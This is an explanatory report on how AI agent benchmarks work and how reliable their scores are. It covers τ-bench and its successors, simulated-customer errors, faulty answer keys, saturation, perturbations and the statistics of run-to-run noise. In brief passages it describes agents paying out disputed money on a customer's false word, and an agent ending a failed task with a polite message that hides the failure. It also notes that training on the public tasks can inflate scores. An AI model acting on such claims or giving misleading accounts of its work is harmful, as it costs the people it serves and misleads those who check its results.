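In one published task, John Smith's phone has shown "No Service" for several hours. The program created the problem with two functions, `turn_airplane_mode_on` and `unseat_sim_card`. The customer has the tools that fix it, `toggle_airplane_mode` and `reseat_sim_card`. The grader checks that the service status is "connected".

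The conversation goes as follows:

1. The agent asks Smith to identify himself and looks up his account by phone number.
2. It asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. Smith's tool reports that airplane mode is on and that the SIM card is invalid. He tells the agent only about airplane mode and the missing signal.
3. The agent asks him to turn airplane mode off. He does, but there is still no signal.
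4. The agent asks about the SIM card. Smith checks and says that the phone doesn't recognize it.
5. The agent asks him to remove the card and put it back. The phone connects, and Smith ends the conversation.

If the agent had stopped after step 3, it would have failed, because the phone still had no service. Fixing only one of the two faults earns no partial credit.

Smith's tool had already shown the invalid SIM card in step 2, but the agent had to ask another question to learn about it. The simulator's instructions encourage this by telling it to reveal information gradually, use a tool only when the agent asks and refuse to perform several actions at once. If an agent sends a list of ten things to try, the simulated customer will ask to start with one.

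### What guiding a user cost in 2025

Barres and colleagues also tested how much harder it is to repair a phone through its owner. They ran the telecom tasks with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, in three settings:

- In the default setting, the agent guides the customer.
- In the no-user setting, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and holds all the tools, including the phone's.
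- In the setting with a given plan, the agent guides the customer but starts with a list of the correct tool calls for both of them.

GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the tasks in the default setting, 18 points less than with no user. The gap for o4-mini was 25 points. In the no-user version of Smith's task, the agent saw the invalid SIM card as soon as it checked the network, and it fixed both faults without sending a message.

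Communication may not explain the whole loss. The agent also learns from the written summary what would count as a solution, which it otherwise has to learn from the customer. Removing the simulated customer also removes any mistakes that customer might make.

An agent may fail because it doesn't work out how to fix the phone, or because it knows how but doesn't get the customer to do it. Giving the agent a plan mostly removes the first problem, so the remaining failures come mainly from carrying out the plan with the customer. Both models did better with a plan, so working out the solution was part of the difficulty, and o4-mini gained more.

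In the default setting, success fell almost to zero when a task needed more than seven actions. Removing the user raised success by 30–40 points on shorter tasks but by less than 20 on longer ones, so the models were also struggling with the repairs themselves.

Barres and colleagues then gave the agents a more detailed policy, with a procedure for each kind of complaint. This helped slightly in the default and no-user settings but hurt both models when they already had a plan. The researchers suggest the extra procedure confused agents that already had the answer.

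### Mistakes by the simulated customer

A language model that plays a customer can fail to follow its instructions, invent details or ask for something the customer isn't meant to want. The agent may then fail because of the simulated customer's mistake. To see how often this happens, Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. The reviewers called a mistake critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

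| Domain | Conversations | With a critical mistake | With only harmless mistakes | With any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Shop | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the customer's tools. To play an airline customer, the simulator has only a paragraph of instructions, which it has to remember and interpret throughout the conversation. When it plays a telecom customer, it can check the phone with a tool, so it has less room to invent an answer if the agent asks about the signal.

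The overall drop in mistakes is too large to be chance, but the drop in critical mistakes is less certain, because three telecom conversations contained critical mistakes, compared with six in retail.

These mistakes limit how high an agent can score. If 13% of airline conversations contain a critical mistake, even a perfect agent would pass only about 87% of the tasks. Different simulators may have different limits, so a score depends partly on which model plays the customer.

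### Faulty tasks and corrected versions

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every shop and airline task and found answer keys that contradicted the policy, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks. In one shop task, the key had the agent exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the key had the agent give a customer $150 for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither.

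They estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. The errors remained in τ²-bench, which reused both domains.

The customers' instructions were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. In some tasks, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the grader accepts only one. The simulator has to guess which card to use, so the agent's grade can depend on that guess.

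Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks, published them as τ-Bench Verified and ran three models on both versions.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 gained 34 points on the airline tasks and went from last to first. The original gaps between the models were small enough to be chance, but this gain is too large for that. GPT-5 may have followed the policy in places where the old answer keys violated it, and the clearer instructions probably helped too.

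Researchers at Princeton University removed the doubtful tasks from their agent leaderboard, HAL, instead of repairing them. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, the page for the original set, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. These include wrong answer keys and vague requests, and some tasks involve dates that have already passed, which makes the requested action impossible. Princeton HAL reports that 13 agents scored between 32.1% and 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks. The smaller set still separated those agents, but each task is worth almost four percentage points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

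Sierra released its own repairs in τ³-bench on March 18, 2026, according to Barres's website. The code repository, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 fixes based on the work of Cuadron and colleagues. Sierra removed incorrect actions from answer keys, clarified instructions, corrected impossible conditions and told simulated customers what to do when their first choice wasn't available. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, also credits outside programmers, including some at Anthropic. Because of these repairs, airline and shop scores from before March 2026 are not directly comparable with later ones.

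### τ³-bench's banking domain

τ³-bench also added a voice version and a fourth domain, a bank. Harbor's *tau3-bench* counts 375 tasks across the four domains, one fewer than the sum of the published figures. The banking domain has 97, according to Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*.

In the older domains, the agent receives the whole policy at the start. In the banking domain, the rules are spread over 698 documents covering 21 product categories, about 195,000 tokens in all. A task requires information from 18.6 documents on average. The agent starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the documents. It has to find the document that mentions one of these tools before it can use the tool or, in some cases, give the tool to the customer.

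In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The rules for that card, combined with its recent transactions, require the agent to cancel it instead. In another, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent should raise the limit first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them.

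The simulated customer follows more specific rules than in the original benchmark. Under one rule, if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer mentions finding one of them in a jacket pocket. When no rule applies, the simulator writes freely. Shi and colleagues reviewed 194 conversations and found critical mistakes by the simulator in only four, or about 2%. The simulator was also a newer model, GPT-5.2, so the rules may not be the only reason for the low error rate.

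At launch, the best agent, GPT-5.2 with a command line for searching the documents, passed 25.5% of the tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 39.7%, up from 24.7% when it had to search. Even with the right documents, agents often misapplied the rules in them.

Giving the agent all 698 documents at once did not help. The best scores were about 12%, probably because the relevant rules were hard to find among hundreds of others. With no documents, the average was about 2%, so agents rarely succeeded on general knowledge of banking alone.

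Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures. In about 23% of them, the agent searched inefficiently or made an unjustified assumption. One customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents considered only credit cards. In about 4%, the agent accepted a false statement by the customer. In one task, after the bank's system reported that a dispute was still under review, the customer claimed that the bank had approved it, and many agents paid out the money without checking.

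### Current scores and saturation

The telecom domain is saturated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the first tests with 49%. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* now lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1%, or roughly one failure in 114 tasks. GLM-4.7-Flash is next at 98.8%, even though it is a small, inexpensive model.

At this level, having to guide a user can lower the leading agents' scores by at most about one point, compared with 18 and 25 points in 2025. The simulated customer must also be more reliable now, because if it still made critical mistakes in 6% of conversations, as in the 2025 review, scores would probably peak near 94%.

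A near-perfect score is weaker evidence about phone problems outside the benchmark. All 2,285 tasks combine the same small set of faults, and the program that generates the tasks is public. The repository has separate instructions for evaluating an agent rather than training one, so Sierra evidently expects some developers to train on the tasks. A model that has practiced on the other 2,171 combinations may have learned how to fix this particular phone rather than how to support customers in general.

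The airline scores leave more room for improvement. Claude Fable 5 led with 79.9% on October 29, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *tau2 bench airline*. That is above the 70% limit that Cuadron and colleagues estimated for the original tasks, so OpenRouter may be using repaired ones. OpenRouter, which directs requests to companies that host models, runs the test mainly to compare these hosts. The same model can perform differently on different hosts, so the published score reflects both the model and its host.

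In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the telecom tasks in its overall index with the banking tasks, which separate the leading models better. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The three are effectively tied, since the 0.8-point gap between first and third is smaller than the value of a single task, which is about one point out of 100 when there are 97 tasks.

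The best banking score has doubled since launch. Better models probably account for most of the increase, but Artificial Analysis also switched to an updated version of the tasks in August. Scores also depend on how the agent searches the documents. At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24.7% with a command line and 17.8% with a keyword search. The UK government's version of the test uses a simple text search by default, so its results may differ from those of testers who give agents a command line.

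Artificial Analysis has since replaced the banking tasks in its index as well, with its own version of AutomationBench, although the banking tasks are far from saturated.

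## How the five differ in structure, and which perturbations each can show

A perturbation lowers a score only if the benchmark contains what the tester wants to change and the grader checks for the resulting errors. A tester can't add an impatient customer to SWE-bench Verified as it stands, because no one talks to the agent. On MCP-Atlas, an agent could wrongly change a record without losing points. The table compares the five benchmarks on the features that determine which perturbations each can show.

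| | Humanity's Last Exam | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | MCP-Atlas | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | One | One | One | One | Many |
| Steps | None without tools | Limit of 250 in mini-SWE-agent runs | One command in the simplest task; up to eight hours in version 4.0 | Nearly 10 calls in reference solutions; limit of 100 | In telecom, 2.3 to 6.0 repairs on average, plus lookups and messages |
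| What the agent can change | Nothing | The project's code | Anything in the container | Some records | The company's database and, through the customer, the phone |
| Freedom of path | Any reasoning, one answer | Any patch that passes | Any commands | Any of the tools offered | Any lookups, but in the shop and airline only one correct set of changes |
| What the grader checks | The answer | Tests on the code | Tests on the final state | Claims in the answer | The final state and some of what the agent told the customer |
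| Where chance enters | Judging model; web pages if the model has tools | Faults in the test environment | Timing, the internet, tasks with random results | Live servers, judging model | The simulated customer |

The row on steps mixes limits with the lengths of reference solutions, so it gives only a rough idea of size. The last row leaves out the variation in a model's replies between attempts at the same task, a source of chance that all five benchmarks share. Even a correct solution can fail because of data or infrastructure errors. When Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) moved more than 80 benchmarks to a common harness in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, such errors caused the official fixes for four SWE-bench Verified tasks to fail.

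### One message or a conversation

In the four single-turn benchmarks, the agent gets the whole request at the start. It can't ask questions, and nobody corrects it if it misreads the request. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that SWE-bench Verified grades only the patch, so an agent gets no credit for asking about an unclear bug report. They cite an experiment on underspecified SWE-bench Verified tasks in which letting an agent ask questions when it was unsure raised the share it solved from 61.2% to 69.4%.

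A conversation gives the agent more chances to go wrong, but the customer's behavior can matter as much as the number of turns. Suppose the agent handles each exchange correctly 98% of the time, and one mistake is enough to fail the task. Over 12 exchanges it succeeds 0.98¹², or about 78%, of the time. If the customer notices half of the mistakes and gets the agent to fix them, lasting mistakes fall to 1% per exchange, and the agent succeeds 0.99¹², or about 89%, of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. Real ones aren't, since an agent that misunderstands the customer early on may repeat the error in every later message.

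Customers can only help correct mistakes whose effects they can see. In the telecom task with two faults, John Smith could see that his phone still had no signal after he turned off airplane mode, so the agent kept looking. An airline customer can't see the reservation database, so if the agent charges for one bag too many and reports that the booking is done, the customer has no reason to object.

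### What tells the agent that it has made a mistake

Running code gives quick feedback. A misspelled variable stops the program with an error message that gives the line number, and a failing test shows which result was wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent can rerun the example from the bug report after every edit, but it can't run the hidden tests. If its repair gives a helper function a different name from the one those tests use, the problem won't show up until grading.

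Business tools usually reject impossible calls but accept calls that are merely wrong. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied failed runs on the original τ-bench. In one, a small Llama model tried to exchange items using an order number it had made up, and the tool returned a message that the order could not be found. In another, a larger Llama model looked up the customer's details, then transferred the customer to a human without making the reservation change the task required. No tool returned an error, and the agent's closing message was polite.

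Even someone who reads the whole transcript may miss such a failure. Naagarajan and Streif had another language model read 660 transcripts and estimate how likely each run was to have failed. When they compared a random failed run with a random successful one, the model had rated the failed run as more suspicious only 43% of the time, no better than chance. The model wasn't given the final database, which determines success, and a successful run can end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one. A better judge might do somewhat better, but Naagarajan and Streif cite a study of τ²-bench that tested five judges with five prompting strategies, and none scored above 65% on the same measure.

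Search results can also quietly mislead an agent. In the Harbor study, Shi and colleagues found that Gemini models often began with the right idea, then abandoned it for conflicting information from the web. The scaffold also affects whether an agent uses feedback. Claude Code and Codex let a model revisit and correct its work, while Terminus-2 moves it through planning, execution and completion with no built-in check.

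Some evidence suggests that agents recover more often when something signals the mistake. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports that a recovery procedure rescued more of the failures whose records contained visible, correctable evidence than of those with no visible signal. Most of that difference came from retrieval tasks, so it may not hold elsewhere. The procedure also broke some runs that had been correct.

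### How often a failed run passes a point of no return

An agent can fail by stopping too early, while the job can still be finished, or by taking an irreversible step that makes the goal impossible to reach. Naagarajan and Streif measured how often failed runs contained such a step.

The τ²-bench experiment replayed each failed run by GPT-4.1 up to a cut at the end of a turn, then carried out the task's reference actions and compared the resulting databases with the correct ones. It repeated this for cuts throughout the run. If the reference actions worked after one cut but not after a later one, something between the two had put the goal out of reach. The SWE-bench Verified experiment replayed runs by CoderForge-32B, a coding agent, inside the benchmark's containers. After each cut, it applied the reference repair and reran the tests. The agents did not continue from the cuts in either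 experiment, so the results show only whether a known solution would still have worked.

| Benchmark | Agent | Failed runs | Share with a point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |
| τ²-bench, shop | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| Original τ-bench, shop | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| Original τ-bench, airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |

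As the paper defines it, the "% recov." column gives the percentage of failures that had become unrecoverable, despite its heading. On SWE-bench Verified, the reference repair kept working throughout the other 92.4% of failed runs.

The coding result depends heavily on what counts as a repair. When Naagarajan and Streif checked only whether the reference patch could still be applied to the agent's files, 52.4% of the failures were unrecoverable. This looks odd, since a patch normally has to apply before the tests can pass. The likely explanation is that a patch replaces specific lines and can't be applied if the agent has already rewritten them. Someone could still fix the bug another way, such as by overwriting the agent's version of the file. If so, the 52.4% mostly reflects how often the agent edited the same lines as the original programmer, and the 7.6% reflects how often it did damage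 that the repair didn't undo.

Naagarajan and Streif also write that the stricter test located a decisive step in 120 of the 198 coding runs. That is hard to reconcile with the 7.6% figure for coding, since 7.6% of 198 is about 15, so the coding figure deserves less trust than the other two.

The gap between 7.6% and 87.4% is what we would expect if agents can easily undo a file edit but not a change to a customer's order. But the agents also differed, which can greatly affect the share. On the shop tasks, it was 2.3% for Llama-3.1-8B on the original version and 63.3% for GPT-4.1 on the τ² version. The Llama model mostly gave up, and an agent that changes nothing can't do permanent damage. On the original airline tasks, the share ranged from 0% to 35.3% when only the model changed.

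The telecom figure may also overstate the lasting harm, because some of the reference actions toggle a setting. If the customer has already turned airplane mode off, replaying the full list of reference actions will turn it back on, and a half-finished repair would then count as hopeless. Naagarajan and Streif checked their method by replaying complete runs. It matched the benchmark's own grading on all 100 telecom runs and on 116 of 120 shop runs, but on only 80 of 100 airline runs, so they left out the τ² airline tasks. The check did not include runs cut off partway through, which is where the toggle problem would arise.

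### Where a tester can intervene

The next table shows which parts of each benchmark a tester can perturb. "With tools" means the perturbation is possible only when the model can search the web or run code. "Scaffold" means the tools belong to the scaffold, so the tester has to change the scaffold instead of the benchmark. "Data" means the agent has no program to repair, but the tester can alter records or documents as long as the correct outcome stays the same.

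| What the tester changes | Humanity's Last Exam | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | MCP-Atlas | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Tool list | With tools | Scaffold | Scaffold | Yes | Yes |
| Tool output | With tools | Scaffold | Scaffold | Yes | Yes |
| Code and files | – | Yes | Yes | Data | Data |
| Computing resources | With tools | Yes | Yes | – | – |

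Four of the seven empty cells are in the user row, because four of the benchmarks are single-turn. A tester can add a simulated user, as SWE-INTERACT did for programming tasks. But the agent must then manage a conversation as well as write a program, so a lower score doesn't isolate the effect of a difficult user.

Humanity's Last Exam has no entry for code and files because its questions don't include any for the agent to work on. MCP-Atlas and τ²-bench have no entry for computing resources because their agents mostly send short requests to other programs. Less memory would affect the agent only if it made a server slow or caused it to fail, and that would appear as a change in tool output.

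Wording is the only thing a tester can change in all five benchmarks in their basic form, so it allows the most direct comparison between them. How the tester changes it depends on the benchmark. In τ²-bench, for example, the simulated customer writes the messages, so the tester has to reword the company's policy or the customer's instructions.

Some of the damage may also have no effect on the score. Confusing variable names might lead an agent on SWE-bench Verified to write a clumsy patch that still passes the tests, and a pushy customer might lead a τ²-bench agent to skip a required confirmation without changing the final database.

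### Whether the benchmarks rank models alike

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In the parts of the data with no missing scores, two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation. The main one is general ability, which correlates positively with scores on all 133 benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified scores correlated strongly with scores on competition mathematics tests, while Terminal-Bench scores correlated with them less clearly.

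Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds one dominant factor, which accounts for about half the variance in its data. A second factor, barely distinguishable from noise, separates agentic tasks from vision and advanced mathematics, and Claude models score highest on it. In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Its method note reverses the two figures, but both are high.

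*Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares two of the benchmarks directly, ranking ten models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two models account for most of the disagreement. Kimi K2 is fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma 4 26B is ninth and sixth. Given those positions, the rank correlation can be at most 0.83, and it is probably not far below that.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated each model's general strength from nine agent benchmarks, adjusting for the scaffold and the tasks. They then checked whether other benchmarks ranked pairs of models in the same order. Terminal-Bench 2.0 matched their estimate on 19 of 21 pairs, τ²-bench on 14 of 15, and SWE-bench Verified, with 20 models, on about 88%. A plain average of the nine scores did worse, matching τ²-bench on only 10 of 15 pairs. The Terminal-Bench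 2.0 and τ²-bench results are imprecise because they cover only seven and six models, and the study compares each benchmark with an overall estimate, not with the other benchmarks.

By contrast, *APTBench* (2025) reports that scores on general tests such as MMLU and MATH correlated only weakly, and mostly negatively, with scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench. The choice of models may explain much of the conflict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos include models ranging from one with a billion parameters to the leading ones, and models that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. The order of models of similar strength can easily change from one benchmark to the next.

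The order of models can also change with the scaffold. In the Harbor study, Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two scaffolds each on 54 benchmarks, and the differences between models were about five times as large as those between scaffolds. But their models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so large differences between models were to be expected. Hardy and colleagues measured the agreement between model rankings from two scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. They estimate that even an unlimited number of extra tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, because more tasks don't even out the effect of the scaffold.

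## Telling a loss of robustness from noise

An agent rarely gets the same score twice, even on an unchanged benchmark. If the score falls after a perturbation, the tester has to work out how much of the fall is chance.

### Where the robustness ratio misleads

The robustness ratio (the pass rate under perturbation divided by the pass rate without it) is unstable when an agent passes few tasks. On a set of 50 tasks, an agent that drops from 5 passes to 4 has a ratio of 0.80, while one that drops from 40 to 39 has a ratio of 0.975.

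Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, which biases it downward. If a perturbation has no effect, and the weaker agent is by chance equally likely to pass 4 or 6 tasks the second time, the ratio is either 0.80 or 1.20. The cap lowers 1.20 to 1, so the average is 0.90, and a harmless perturbation seems to reduce the agent's performance by a tenth.

Losses and gains can also cancel out. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, reports that GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two identical runs. But 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time, because the agent lost 24 tasks and gained 24 others. If a perturbation had caused those changes, the ratio would still be 1, even though the agent would be failing 24 tasks it used to pass. A tester can avoid this problem by publishing the numbers of lost and gained tasks along with the ratio.

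### The chance of succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for τ-bench because a company's agent has to handle the same kind of request many times. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds on all *k* attempts with probability *p*ᵏ. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of *p*ᵏ over all tasks.

The tester doesn't know *p*, so they run the task *n* times and count *c* successes. The obvious estimate, (c/n)ᵏ, is too high on average when *k* is more than 1. A better method is to consider every possible set of *k* attempts from the *n*. If C(n,k) is the number of such sets, then C(c,k) of them contain only successes, so

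pass^k = average over tasks of C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k).

Any given set of *k* attempts has a probability of *p*ᵏ of containing only successes, so the share of all such sets that contain only successes equals *p*ᵏ on average. For 8 successes in 10 attempts and *k* = 5, this share is 56 ÷ 252, or 0.22, while raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 0.8⁵, or 0.33.

Two agents can both have a pass^1 of 0.90 but differ in pass^8. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If the second always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is still 0.90. A company could give a person the tasks the second agent never solves, but the first agent might fail on any task.

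Real agents fall between these extremes. If GPT-4o's 61% pass rate on τ-bench's shop tasks had applied equally to every task, its pass^8 would have been 2% instead of about 25%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably.

Without a perturbation, pass^k mainly measures consistency. In τ-bench it also reflects small changes in the conversation, because the simulated customer words things differently each time. A larger k can make a perturbation's small effect easier to see. If a perturbation lowers an agent's chance of success on every task from 100% to 98%, pass^1 falls by 2 points and pass^8 by 15.

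### How precise a single score is

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks someone could have written. The standard error is the typical distance between an agent's score on this sample and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of such tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for pass/fail tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. The table applies the formula to a score of 80% from one run. The last column is 1.96 standard errors, and the range that far above and below the score should contain the true score about 95% of the time.

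| Tasks | Example | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | τ²-bench, airline | 5.7 points | ±11.1 |
| 66 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 4.9 points | ±9.7 |
| 89 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 4.2 points | ±8.3 |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 points | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | MCP-Atlas | 1.3 points | ±2.5 |

The formula combines luck in which tasks are in the benchmark and in how the agent does on each attempt. On 100 tasks, it gives 3 points for both agents that pass 90%. But if each agent repeats the same 100 tasks, the first agent's score will typically vary by 3 points, while the second's won't vary at all.

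Repeated runs reduce only the random variation between attempts at the same task. Miller gives an example in which the chance of solving each task ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across the benchmark. Two runs per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds.

Rewording tasks doesn't add independent tasks either. If a tester writes five versions of each of 50 tasks, an agent that can't do a task will probably fail all five versions. Miller shows the effect on MGSM, which has 250 math questions in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the translations of each question gives 1.62. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, each with all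 its paraphrases.

### Comparing the same tasks before and after

Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks with and without a perturbation, with these results:

| | Passes with perturbation | Fails with perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without | 350 | 50 |
| Fails without | 25 | 75 |

The agent fails 50 tasks it had passed and passes 25 it had failed, so its score falls from 80% to 75%. A tester who treats the two runs as unrelated would combine their standard errors, 1.79 and 1.94 points, to get √(1.79² + 1.94²), or 2.6 points. The 95% range for the drop would then run from −0.2 to 10.2 points, which includes zero, so the tester couldn't rule out chance.

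A paired comparison scores each lost task as −1, each gained task as +1 and each unchanged task as 0. The average change is −25 ÷ 500, or −0.05. The average squared change is 75 ÷ 500, or 0.15, so the variance is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The standard error is √(0.1475 ÷ 500), or about 1.7 points. The 95% range for the drop is 1.6 to 8.4 points, which excludes zero, so chance alone is now an unlikely explanation.

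The unpaired calculation gives a wider range because it allows for the chance that the second run got harder tasks. That can't have happened here, because both runs used the same tasks.

For such comparisons, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that the difference between the numbers of lost and gained tasks should be at least 1.96 × √(lost + gained). With 75 changed results, the difference has to be at least 17, and here it is 25. The number of changed results alone is weak evidence, since 17% of GPT-5 mini's results changed with no perturbation.

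The rule also prevents some false alarms. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on condensing an agent's history, reports two runs of each of seven setups on the same 50 tasks. One setup solved 17 tasks in the first run and 25 in the second, a rise of 16 percentage points although nothing had changed. The second run failed 5 tasks that the first had solved and solved 13 that the first had failed. The difference, 8, is just below the 8.3 that the rule requires.

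Detecting a small loss takes many more tasks. If 15% of results change and the true loss is 2 points, the expected difference reaches the rule's threshold only at about 1,440 tasks. Even then, a tester would detect the loss only about half the time.

A tester with a fixed set of tasks can instead run each one several times and average its results before comparing. Wang (2025) did something similar in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, comparing two versions of a model on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the difference between the versions was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task over five successive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging helped because most of the noise came from the attempts and not the choice of tasks. It should also help in a perturbation experiment, which compares an agent with itself.

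### How much identical runs differ

The most extensive measurements are on SWE-bench Verified. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, with ten runs of all 500 tasks for each of the 12 combinations. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Within a combination, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

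Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs identical. Small rounding differences and the way servers group requests can change a word, which can affect everything that follows. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. The first then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

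In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran newer models three times each on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Pro. The table shows some of their results.

| Tasks | Agent | Three scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 74.0%, 75.5%, 75.5% | 0.9 points |
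| Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent | 72.0%, 71.5%, 74.0% | 1.3 points |
| Verified | MiniMax-M3 in mini-SWE-agent | 78.0%, 71.5%, 76.0% | 3.3 points |
| Pro | MiniMax-M3 in mini-SWE-agent | 60.0%, 64.0%, 56.0% | 4.0 points |

Three runs give only a rough idea of an agent's variability. Still, MiniMax-M3's score could have dropped 6.5 points by chance between one run before a harmless perturbation and one run after it.

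Many agents' scores vary less than the standard-error formula suggests, because the agents always pass some tasks and always fail others. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could add variation. For a session of four attempts per task, the estimated standard deviation of the score was 1.0 points, while the formula gives 1.75.

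A leading model's results can vary even less between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. The model got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six tasks. Counting only full credit, its pass^1 was 87% and its pass^5 was 84%. If other leading agents are this consistent, a fall of a few points under perturbation will be easier to detect in them than in the older models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

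The number of runs a tester needs depends on this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs two runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference on the same tasks. The same chance of detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Terminal-Bench 2.1's leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

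Other benchmarks have more sources of variation. On τ²-bench, the simulated customer can make mistakes, and on MCP-Atlas, changing the judging model can move a score by several points. A tester should therefore use the same simulator and judge before and after a perturbation.

### Test errors and tied agents

A precise score can still be wrong if the tests are flawed. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, they compared the official results of the top 30 agents with results from a stronger set of tests. For the median agent, the stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the patches that had officially passed.

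The tests were more lenient to some agents than to others, so correcting for leniency could change the ranking. The rejection rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%, and after allowing for chance it still had a spread of about 2 points. Neighboring agents' scores typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. The correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that weren't tied. Removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8, so the order of neighbors was mostly noise even before the correction.

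The correction did affect broader comparisons. Before it, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, but afterwards the leading group had only five agents. These results depend on the strengthened tests being correct, and Dong and colleagues could only simulate the opposite error, in which tests reject good patches.

Liu and colleagues also found that none of the 29 neighboring pairs in the top 30 differed significantly. Both groups used results from the same leaderboard, so this is not independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues' test can detect differences, however. On the full original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs differed significantly.

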